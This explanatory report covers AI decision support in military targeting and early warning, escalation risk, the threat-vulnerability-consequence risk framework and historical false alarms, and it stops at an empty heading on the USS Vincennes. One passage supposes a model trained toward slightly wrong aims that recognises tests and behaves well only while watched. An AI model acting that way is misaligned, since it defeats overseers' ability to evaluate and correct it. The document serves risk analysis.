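# Anticipating failure and unintended escalation before governments deploy AI

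## What decision support systems do and how their use can lead to escalation

A decision support system is software that turns data into warnings, assessments, target lists or ranked options for a person who formally decides. Armed forces have used such software for decades, much of it built on hand-written rules. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from data, and some include large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so they can combine more images, intercepted messages and written reports than any staff could review. An error in their output can now quickly reach a commander and, through the commander's order, affect a rival government. Officials and researchers therefore try to work out in advance how such systems could fail, and especially how a failure could unintentionally escalate a conflict.

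In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide what decision support systems do into describing, predicting and recommending. Descriptive software filters and flags information. Predictive software might forecast where enemy troops will move, and software that recommends might nominate a target or propose a course of action. A system may do only one of these.

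Many decision support systems keep working after a decision is made, so the word "support" can mislead. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions. The software collects data of every kind in one store, generates information from it for particular users, and lets those users build their own displays. It also shares the store with other units, exchanges data directly with existing military systems, and automates some of the steps needed to carry out a decision.

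### One request, from data to order

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how such a system would handle an imagined request. Intelligence analysts ask it to find and rank targets in their area. The software draws on intercepted communications between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. It fuses these sources by linking items that seem to concern the same place or unit, then returns a ranked list of targets. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources, and an estimate of the likely harm to nearby civilians and civilian buildings.

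An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the decision support system pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. New intelligence then suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The revised option relies on a munition with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. If the commander approves, software can also transmit the order. In Maven Smart System, the main American system of this kind, human approval automatically sends target data and fire orders to artillery units, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

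People act at several points in this sequence and make the final decision, but the commander chooses among candidates that software has already selected, ordered and scored. If the model misses a clinic beside the vehicles, the estimate of civilian harm is too low, and nothing on the screen shows the error. People may never look at a site that the model ranks fortieth. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore reject the assumption that a system preserves human judgement merely because a human signs the order.

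### The difference from autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI; some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun divide military targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Militaries can use decision support systems in any phase, although Blanchard and Bruun judge that using them to set a campaign's goals is still more an aspiration than a reality.

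An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Designers can restrict an autonomous weapon to certain target types, a certain area or a certain length of time, and can give its operator an off switch. These measures do little to protect against a bad recommendation. The safeguard in that case is meaningful human control, which means control by a person who has the time, information, training and authority to reject what the machine proposes.

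In the field, the same equipment can be decision support or an autonomous weapon, depending on its setting. The American Patriot air defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without waiting for the operator. How a system was classified when the government bought it therefore does not determine how much a human will control.

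### What governments use, and what they are only considering

Targeting is the best documented use of decision support systems. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, without much success. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people with Maven were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during that year's campaign against Iran. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. Journalists and researchers have also described Ukraine's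 Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which all process intelligence to support military decisions, usually about targets.

There is also solid evidence that militaries use AI to analyse intelligence. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that American forces were using chatbot-style tools for this during deployments, according to *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Until 2026, the Pentagon also used Anthropic's language model Claude to analyse intelligence data through Maven, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

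Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that armed forces are developing and adopting language models to help plan attacks, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition to use against a target. Larger planning applications are still only proposals. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose one system to plan the resupply of ammunition to artillery and another to help schedule a day's air missions, and they state that neither exists. The main obstacle they found was access to data, because much of what the software would need is in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep in their own formats.

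The public evidence is much thinner for strategic early warning (notice that a rival is preparing to attack) and for advice to leaders in a crisis. Blanchard and Bruun point to research on AI for strategic warning and suggest that wargames run with AI may already influence high-level goals indirectly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Chinese experiments with strategic as well as tactical systems. They say such software could help a senior commander by flagging an adversary's unusual behaviour and suggesting ways to deter it. None of this establishes that any government relies on AI for either purpose, but much is secret, so it can't be ruled out either. A researcher interviewed for Project Ploughshares' *Q&A* adds that the exact role of these systems is hard to track even when they are publicly known, because they can serve so many steps of a decision.

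### Three ways a conflict escalates

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. More violence is therefore not always escalation, and an act that seems routine to one side can be escalation to the other. RAND's researchers compare escalation to climbing across a treacherous slope with the worst outcome at the bottom. They prefer this image to the ladder that strategists have long used, because nobody can fall up a ladder, whereas governments do escalate without meaning to.

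Deliberate escalation occurs when a government knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy.

In inadvertent escalation, a government also acts intentionally, but it fails to foresee how threatening the other side will find the act. In 1950, after expelling the North Korean army from the South, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. American officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China's leaders judged the advance unacceptable and sent in their army, which prolonged the war by two years.

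Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

Unintended escalation can be inadvertent or accidental. Deterrence does little against either kind, because a threat can only dissuade leaders who know they are deciding whether to escalate. Better knowledge of the rival's thresholds reduces inadvertent escalation, while reliable equipment, clear orders and competent crews reduce accidents.

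Decision support systems can contribute to accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. If a model mistakes a neutral ship for a hostile one and a crew fires on it, the result could be accidental escalation. Inadvertent escalation does not require a technical error. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target purely because they suited the job, but Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Software that ranked weapons only by military usefulness would not have warned against the choice. RAND also notes that the types can overlap. A government that hits back after a false report of an attack is escalating deliberately, but the cause looks more like an accident. A faulty warning system could produce such a report.

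There is disagreement about how often such episodes end in war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, since few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation, although incidents can escalate a crisis. This is reassuring, but a leader can authorise a war because of a false report, and most of the historical record comes from crises in which people gathered and weighed the information at human speed.

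### Speed, trust and unfamiliar conditions

Speed is one of the main attractions of these systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that take hours or even days into seconds, and that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Even if both statements are true, the human decision can get worse because there is less time to check, consult and reconsider before acting, a problem known as decision compression. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned of this when they said that targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

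Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Lack of time makes this bias more dangerous. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a useful output, often after seeing the machine make a mistake.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. CSET's 2025 review of military decision support warns that AI systems are prone to fail when the difference is meaningful, and an enemy has good reason to create one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that developers rewarded for following existing doctrine and that then meets an opponent who uses irregular tactics.

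### Why the analysis has to come before use

Software companies often release a product, watch where it fails and repair it. That is a reasonable way to learn for a photo application, but a government cannot undo a missile strike after it finds a fault in the target list, and a rival that has mobilised its forces in response may not believe that software was to blame.

CSET points out that data about combat and war are scarce, which limits what a model can learn. It also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as the path of a missile, from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Some uncertainty about what an enemy will do remains however much data a government collects. The people who supervise the system face the same scarcity, since they can learn little from its good record over a hundred quiet months about how it will perform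 in a week when two nuclear powers are close to war.

Finally, a system is hard to withdraw once other work depends on it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data. As older systems are retired, the Pentagon has fewer to fall back on if it needs to withdraw Maven.

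The Pentagon's removal of Claude gives some idea of how long it takes to withdraw a model. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article that relays BBC reporting, says that the Pentagon planned to remove the company's products by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was embedded in several systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the under secretary in charge told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He also said that the work in Maven had moved months earlier, so replacing one model inside a platform may be fairly quick. But the government wanted this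 withdrawal, which arose from a contract dispute, and rival models were available. Withdrawing a model because of a safety fault discovered during a war would probably be harder.

The alternative is hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before the system is used. A failure mode is a specific way the software or its users can go wrong. *Converging Risks*, a 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, organises the search around threat, vulnerability and consequence.

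### The cost of waiting

Caution about adopting decision support systems also carries risk, because existing procedures fail too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software does not tire, and it can notice patterns that people miss. Staffs that copy target data between spreadsheets and slides can also end up with conflicting versions, and those errors can kill civilians or friendly troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that developers hope decision support will give commanders a fuller picture and help them meet their legal obligations, but also that the software, its users and their interaction introduce biases and uncertainties.

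Delay can also make militaries miss opportunities. American doctrine allows 72 hours to plan a day's air missions, so a target that suddenly becomes urgent may have to wait three or four days unless one of the few aircraft in reserve can attack it. One of the two CSET researchers saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

It is less clear how much of the promised accuracy these systems have delivered. The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 measures staffing rather than mistakes. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) analysed early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The companion article in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), reports no evidence that it made targeting more accurate either. A rise in deaths after the software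 was introduced does not prove that the software caused it, since the pace and aims of a campaign can change at the same time. However, those who promise fewer errors still have to show that the software reduces them.

The harm from delaying a system also depends on its use. Faster targeting makes artillery use up ammunition faster, so holding back a resupply planner for more tests could leave guns without shells during a war. An equal delay to a system that would advise leaders in a nuclear crisis would postpone a benefit that is so far hypothetical.

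## The threat, vulnerability and consequence framework

*Converging Risks* uses the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) defines threat as the actors, intentions and capabilities that create a path to harm. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat take effect, whether in software, an organisation or the way people work with a machine. Consequence is the resulting harm, which can include deaths, escalation and lost trust.

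Separating threat, vulnerability and consequence is useful because a government can often lower a risk without removing its source. Vaccination made people less susceptible to polio and slowed its spread, so the danger fell sharply even though the virus survived. Cold War hotlines made the superpowers less likely to misread each other, and arms treaties limited the damage a war could do, although the hostility remained. Because the framework multiplies the three terms, halving any one of them halves the risk if the other two stay the same.

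### Origins, and what "shared" means

American security agencies applied the formula to terrorism long before they applied it to AI. For terrorism, each term can stand for a measurable quantity. Threat is the chance that someone attempts an attack in a given year. Vulnerability, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Risk Lexicon* (2010), is commonly the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. Consequence is the loss if it does. Suppose a port faces a 10% annual chance of an attempt, half of all attempts would succeed, and a success would cost $200 million. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $10 million a year.

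The department compiled the lexicon because its offices used the same words in different ways. A working group collected definitions, reconciled those that conflicted and compared the results with outside glossaries, including Canadian, Australian and New Zealand ones. Only 50 of the 123 terms in the 2010 edition appeared in any of those glossaries. Close allies sometimes used the same term differently. For example, the Canadian definition of "critical infrastructure" focused on networks that depend on one another, while Americans used the phrase more broadly.

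FAS wants to give people who work on AI a similar common language. In 2025 and 2026 it held six roundtables on subjects such as nuclear command, biosecurity and military decision-making, with support from the Future of Life Institute. More than 300 people attended its workshops. The organisers had found that specialists in each field discussed AI mostly among themselves, while officials had to deal with all these fields without a common vocabulary.

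"Shared" therefore describes a framework that different experts and agencies can use together. It does not mean that the American, Chinese and Russian governments have agreed on a method, and FAS did not seek consensus even among its own participants. The practical benefit is modest. An intelligence officer who worries about forged images and a psychologist who worries about tired staff can record both concerns in one document and notice that tired staff are more likely to accept forged images.

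### Applying it to an invented warning tool

Suppose a government buys software to warn of an attack by a neighbouring state. The tool combines satellite images, ship positions, intercepted radio messages and news reports. Every morning it gives the defence minister's staff an estimated percentage chance of an attack within ten days, and the minister decides whether to put forces on alert.

Analysts first have to decide what to count as part of the system. FAS argues that they should usually include the people and organisation around the AI. Here that includes the companies that supply the images, the duty officers who read the score and the rule for when to tell the minister about it. Analysts who examined only the model would miss an officer reporting a score of 48% as "likely".

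The next step is to list what could start a failure, what would let it spread and what harm could follow. Each entry should suggest something people can count or observe, as in this partial list.

| Term | Entry | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The neighbour plants false data to hide or simulate an attack | Intelligence on its methods and motives; number of attempts detected |
| Threat | A routine exercise resembles preparations for war | Number of large exercises near the border each year |
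| Threat | A supplier changes its data format without notice | Unannounced changes per month |
| Vulnerability | The model performs badly in unfamiliar conditions | False alarms and missed attacks in tests on new kinds of data |
| Vulnerability | Apparently separate reports come from one original source | Share of high scores that depend on a single source |
| Vulnerability | Officers accept the score too readily, or ignore it | Planted errors caught, and sound warnings dismissed, in timed exercises |
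| Vulnerability | Staff can no longer produce a warning without the tool | Time needed to make an assessment by hand |
| Consequence | The government mobilises for no reason | Forces moved; hours needed to recall them |
| Consequence | The neighbour mobilises in return | Range of responses that players choose in wargames |
| Consequence | The tool misses a real attack | Hours of warning lost |

Analysts can then join entries into a chain. The neighbour's annual exercise is larger than usual. The model has seen only smaller exercises, so it produces a high score. Two officers accept the score because three reports appear to agree, although all three rely on pictures from one company. The minister orders an alert, and the neighbour sees troops approaching the border.

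Setting out the chain shows more clearly where the government can intervene. The government can't cancel the neighbour's exercise, but it can require officers to trace each report to its origin before anyone calls the minister. According to FAS, defenders can often influence vulnerability most directly, because it results from their own choices about design, staffing and procedure.

The entries under consequence need more than a single score. FAS distinguishes how large a harm is, how long it lasts and how deeply it affects political, economic and social life. An alert that ends the same afternoon might do little harm. If the neighbour responds by stationing an extra division at the border for ten years, the same alert has done far more damage, even if nobody dies.

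Some entries could go under more than one heading. If a supplier changes its data format without notice, the change that starts the failure is a threat, but the government's dependence on that supplier is a vulnerability. When analysts are only trying to find possible failures, it hardly matters which heading they choose, as long as they record the entry. The choice matters more once they score each heading and multiply the scores.

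### Where the multiplication misleads

Suppose the analysts want to estimate the risk from false warnings. Threat is now the chance that a false warning appears in a given month, vulnerability is the chance that staff accept it, and consequence is the harm if they do, measured in arbitrary points. The figures below are invented, and calm and crisis months are equally likely.

| | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Risk |
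|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calm month | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Crisis month | 0.35 | 0.8 | 180 | 50.4 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.5 | 100 | 25.3 |

An analyst who knows only the average of each term would multiply 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 and get 10. The true average risk is 25.3, about two and a half times as much. Multiplying the averages underestimates the risk because it ignores the fact that the three terms rise together. In a crisis, the neighbour moves its forces in unusual ways, so false warnings become more common. Staff also have less time to check them, and the armies are readier to fight.

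This mistake can also put risks in the wrong order. A second tool might have a threat of 0.2, a vulnerability of 0.5 and a consequence of 120 in every month. Its risk of 12 seems higher than the 10 calculated for the first tool. A government with money to repair only one would choose the second, although the first is more than twice as dangerous.

Crises are rarer than this example assumes, but the shortcut still understates the risk. If one month in a hundred is a crisis, the true average risk is 0.70, while the shortcut gives 0.24. That one month accounts for over 70% of the risk.

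Correcting the arithmetic requires defining vulnerability as the chance that staff accept a false warning *when one appears*. Most false warnings in the original example appear in crises, so that chance is 0.725 instead of 0.5. Likewise, the average harm from the false warnings that staff accept is about 174.5 points instead of 100. Multiplying 0.2 × 0.725 × 174.5 gives 25.3 again. In practice, however, analysts need evidence from crises to do this, and FAS notes that there are few if any cases of AI supporting decisions in nuclear or near-nuclear confrontations.

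*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula, which American officials used in protecting infrastructure from terrorists, ignores correlations among its terms. It also argues that the numbers are subjective and that risks calculated this way cannot properly be added together. For instance, if two headquarters use the same warning tool, false alarms at both might cause one mobilisation instead of two, or a much larger one because each alarm seems to confirm the other. Adding two separate risk estimates would give the wrong total in either case.

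Haimes (2011), in *On the Complex Quantification of Risk*, likewise treats a terrorist threat and the state of its target as interdependent. He recommends measuring a system's vulnerability through the states it can be in. For the warning tool, this means assessing vulnerability separately in calm and in crisis.

### Adversaries who adapt

Cox's other main objection is that intelligent opponents choose what to do based on what they know, including what the defender has done. A fixed probability for each kind of attack leaves this out.

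Suppose the neighbour is certain to try once to deceive the warning tool, through either the satellite images or the radio intercepts. A successful deception would do 100 points of harm. Intelligence suggests an 80% chance that the neighbour will choose the images. Forged images would succeed 60% of the time and fake radio traffic 50%. The government can reduce these success rates by a total of 50 percentage points, divided between them as it likes.

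If analysts treat the 80% as fixed, they should spend all the money on the images and cut the success rate there to 10%. The calculated risk is then 18 points, 8 from images and 10 from radio. But a neighbour that learns of the improvement will switch to radio, where deception still works half the time, and the real risk will be 50. Spending the money to cut both success rates to 30% gives a higher calculated risk, 30, but it stays the same whichever route the neighbour takes.

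Cox recommends that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. This method assumes that the defender understands what the attacker wants and what it can observe, which is a lot to assume about a foreign government. But fixing the probabilities in advance amounts to assuming that the attacker will not react at all.

### What survives the criticism

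The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was less critical of the framework in its general form, calling it "philosophically suitable" for breaking risk into parts. It wrote the relationship as Risk = *f*(T, V, C), meaning only that risk depends on the three terms in some way. This form allows the terms to affect one another. FAS cites the review, along with Cox, for the warning that threat, vulnerability and consequence are not always independent.

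FAS replies to the criticism by calling the formula a heuristic for organising thought rather than a literal equation. It accepts that attackers adapt, that defensive measures can shift weaknesses elsewhere and that the consequences of one event influence later behaviour. This is a good defence of the warning tool's list of entries, which required no multiplication. But a minister cannot judge from a list whether one tool is riskier than another, or whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Analysts who need to make these judgements will have to use numbers, and they should at least report separate figures for calm and crisis.

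They can also work backwards when nobody can estimate the threat. The Department of Homeland Security calls this break-even analysis: analysts calculate how likely a threat would have to be for a safeguard to be worthwhile. Suppose that, with the crisis figures for the warning tool, requiring a second, independent source would cut vulnerability from 0.8 to 0.4. The rule also delays genuine warnings, which does harm equivalent to 2 points a month. It is worthwhile if the monthly chance of a false warning exceeds 2 ÷ (0.4 × 180), or just under 3%. Officials then need to judge only whether the true figure is above or below 3%.

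### Threat when nobody intends harm

In addition to its main formula, FAS defines threat as Intent × Capability. Taken literally, this would make the risk of every accident zero, because accidents involve no intent. FAS clearly does not mean that, since it later applies the word "threat" to accidental and organisational routes to harm and says that some risks need no malicious actor. But a team that adopts the narrower definition could leave out the failures most relevant to unintended escalation.

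The same ambiguity exists in homeland security. FEMA, the US disaster agency, reproduces a 2010 definition of threat that covers natural and man-made occurrences as well as people, so a solar storm that disables a satellite would qualify. But the entry on adversaries in the Department of Homeland Security's lexicon describes a threat as having both intent and capability. The lexicon also has a separate term, "accidental hazard", for a source of harm arising from negligence, error or unintended failure.

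For decision support, the simplest solution is to list hostile acts and accidental hazards separately under threat, because they call for different methods. A cable's past rate of accidental failure is a reasonable guide to its future rate. Past attacks are a less reliable guide, because a hostile government may look for another weak point after engineers repair the first.

Governments react to each other, so a consequence for one state can be a threat to another. If a false warning leads one state to mobilise, its analysts will record the mobilisation as a consequence. The neighbour's analysts will record the same troops as a threat, and whatever their government does next will become a new threat to the first state. A risk table that covers only the first state will include the mobilisation but miss the neighbour's response.

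The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, considers how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. It therefore covers risks that involve no attacker, such as a confusing display, as well as sabotage. Its four functions are to govern, by assigning responsibility and setting policy; to map the setting and its possible harms; to measure the risks; and to manage them. FAS associates the framework with a repeating cycle of anticipating trouble, withstanding it and recovering.

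The two approaches are compatible because the chance that a threat arises, multiplied by the chance that it then takes effect, equals the likelihood of harm that NIST uses. NIST's approach is easier to apply to ordinary malfunctions and provides a routine for revisiting them. Dividing likelihood into threat and vulnerability helps more when a rival government may be looking for weaknesses, since it prompts analysts to ask what that government will do after they fix one.

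### Five questions and three views of AI

Officials who fill in a risk table have usually already assumed something about what AI is and where it is going. FAS suggests five questions that expose such assumptions in any policy proposal:

1. Who or what is the relevant actor: people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves?
2. What arguments, evidence and historical comparisons does the proposal rely on?
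3. What kind of risk or opportunity does it concentrate on?
4. What evidence would support or challenge the existence of that risk or opportunity?
5. Will the evidence arrive in time for policymakers to change course, and can they get it sooner?

Assessments of threat, vulnerability and consequence depend heavily on which of three views of AI a person holds. The Federation of American Scientists labels them mirage, normal technology and autonomous power. Its booklet for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, illustrates the difference with AI-assisted cyberattacks. People who regard AI as mostly hype would consider the danger overrated. Those who see AI as a normal technology might expect defences to spread over a couple of decades and keep the problem manageable. Those who expect superintelligence might fear autonomous attacks beyond human control in the near future and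 call for a revolutionary change in regulation.

On the mirage view, the important actors in the warning tool case are the company that sells it and the officials who believe the sales pitch. The natural comparisons are cryptocurrencies and earlier periods when enthusiasm for AI collapsed. The main risk is that the government buys a tool that does not work. To find out whether it works, officials could insist on an independent trial against experienced human analysts before signing a contract. The booklet itself says that leading models are improving rapidly, which counts against the belief that their limitations will persist. The procurement advice is sound even if that belief is wrong, because an impressive model can still predict war poorly.

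Someone who considers AI a normal technology would concentrate on the duty officers and their organisation. This view still treats AI as important, comparing it to steam and electricity, which transformed economies as factories and institutions gradually reorganised around them. The tool might work well in a pilot project and fail in messier conditions, or officers might trust it too much. Exercises and records of near misses can provide evidence of both problems, but evidence from real crises would come slowly and possibly too late.

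The autonomous power view adds the AI itself to the list of actors. Its supporters expect that AI systems may become far more capable than people and pursue their own aims, and they draw comparisons with biological evolution and pandemics. On this view, a vulnerability can create a threat. Training may reward a model for something close to, but not exactly, what its designers want, and weak oversight may miss the difference. A model might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, which makes the fourth and fifth questions especially hard to answer.

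The danger of a conflict between the warning tool's aims and the government's depends on what the software has permission to do. A model that only produces a percentage has little room to act. The danger would be much greater if it could also redirect satellites, write to commanders and decide which reports the staff see. FAS compares such a system to an insider with trusted credentials and detailed knowledge of the organisation.

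FAS bases most of its analysis on the second and third views. It also identifies measures that all three camps could support for different reasons: better testing, more openness about what systems can do, and officials with enough technical knowledge to question the claims of developers and critics. For the warning tool, all three camps have reason to demand an independent test before purchase. They would probably disagree about how much authority to give the software after it passes.

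### The pillars and the layers of defence

FAS organises its recommendations into a foundation and five pillars, and states how each would affect threat, vulnerability and consequence. The second pillar, the technical layer, covers the models, the computing power behind them and access to both.

| Recommendation | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation: government expertise and coordination | Clearer view of what rivals and AI systems can do | Better oversight of systems the state buys | Better preparation for crises |
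| 1. Testing and early warning | Earlier detection of dangerous abilities | Discovery of unreliable systems | More time to act before harm spreads |
| 2. Control of the technical layer | Less access for hostile users; fewer stolen models | Fewer insecure models in important systems | Some routes to severe misuse closed |
| 3. Rules for deployment in organisations | Fewer accidental and organisational causes of harm | Less misplaced trust; clearer responsibility | More time for deliberation and restraint |
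| 4. Advantage for defenders | Higher costs for attackers | Stronger systems before attack tools spread | Slower and smaller attacks |
| 5. Resilience | Less reward for attacking | Backups and recovery plans | Less panic, escalation and lasting damage |

The booklet divides the same programme into six recommendations because it separates early warning from testing. Every cell in the table has an entry, which shows how the measures could support one another but gives little help to a government that can afford only two of them. FAS does indicate that deployment rules mainly address vulnerability and consequence, while resilience mainly addresses consequence. For a decision support system, the third pillar is the most specific, because it covers independent review, records of what the system did and tests of whether people can really overrule it.

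FAS drew these proposals from existing research and discussions with experts. It does not report a trial in which agencies that used the framework on real systems found more failures than agencies that did not. The case for the framework rests on its logic and on the long use of similar methods in other fields. When applied to terrorism, those methods had the problems that Cox described.

The pillars follow the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, which treats each safeguard as a slice with holes. A failure gets through when the holes line up. A government can therefore combine imperfect safeguards, such as a tested model, a trained officer, a second source of information and a hotline to a neighbouring country. FAS wants policy to add safeguards and to gather evidence about where existing ones are failing.

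How much a second defence helps depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. In an example from the Department of Homeland Security lexicon, one defence against an attack fails 10% of the time and another fails 30% of the time. Together they let through 0.1 × 0.3, or 3% of attacks. The same arithmetic would apply to an officer who misses one false warning in ten and a second reviewer who misses three in ten of those the officer missed. But suppose the officer's mistakes all come from convincing forged images, and the reviewer looks at the same images and accepts them too. Then the second review catches none of the officer's mistakes, and 10% of false warnings still get through.

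Before buying another safeguard, a government should find out what its existing ones share, such as a data supplier, an underlying model, or the same few exhausted people. It is unlikely to find every connection. Normal accident theory, which holds that we should expect accidents in complex and tightly linked systems, implies that some connections will become visible only under stress.

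## What past failures of military decision support show

Armed forces have used computers to warn of attack since the 1950s, and several of these systems have failed in ways investigators could later study. The failures give some evidence on whether analysts can find serious weaknesses in advance or whether such weaknesses appear only under stress. These older systems did not learn from data, but their users, like users of newer systems, had minutes, sometimes less, to decide whether to trust the output.

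### NORAD's false alarms, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Commanders put missile crews on higher alert. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, although he was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars that sent data to the computers. None had detected a launch, and the alert ended within minutes.

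The false missile warning came from test data that had entered the live warning system. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) notes that a ground station circuit also failed briefly at the same time, a coincidence that would have been hard to predict.

Before the 1979 false alarm, analysts already had evidence that simulated missiles could be reported to commanders as real. NORAD had no separate facility for testing software, so it ran tests on equipment connected to the live displays. It built a separate facility only after the alarm. A simulation tape had also contributed to a false warning 17 years earlier. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a tape of a simulated launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida.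 The political scientist Scott Sagan recounts this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his history of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces.

In the next false alarm, on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Seconds later the number rose, then the screens cleared, then more missiles appeared. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off from Hawaii. Officers soon had reason to doubt the warning, because the Pentagon's screens showed a different pattern and no sensor had detected a launch. The false figures appeared again three days later.

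Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false warnings of a missile attack for the Senate Armed Services Committee. A 46-cent computer chip had failed in the equipment that sent warnings from NORAD to other headquarters. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages laid out like real attack reports, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip turned some zeros into twos.

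The chip and the message format were both vulnerabilities under FAS's definition because they were weaknesses in a technical system. Nobody could have known which chip would fail or when, but an engineer who asked what the other headquarters would see if one digit changed in transit would have found the weakness in the message format. NORAD later took the ordinary steps of changing the test message and adding an automatic check for corrupted data.

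### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computers gave the warning their highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he could not yet be sure. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars then showed no missiles.

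Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. The satellite's designers knew that reflections were a problem and had chosen an orbit from which rising missiles would appear against dark space. That night, the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up so that reflections reached the sensor anyway. The Soviet military had put the system into service only the year before. The alignment depends on the season and the hour, so a longer trial, with a second satellite in a different orbit as a check, might have revealed the problem. This is less certain than in the NORAD cases, because the designers had looked for this type of error and believed they had dealt with it.

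The evidence is also weaker. The Soviet government published no inquiry, the public learned of the alarm only in the 1990s, and much of the story comes from Petrov's interviews. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had passed the warning on as genuine, and they might have waited for radar confirmation.

Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it depended on the assumption that the United States would attack with many missiles at once. If the United States had launched only a few missiles first, perhaps to destroy the Soviet command, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a true warning. Five years later, the crew of the USS Vincennes also relied on its expectations when it interpreted its displays, and it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

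### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

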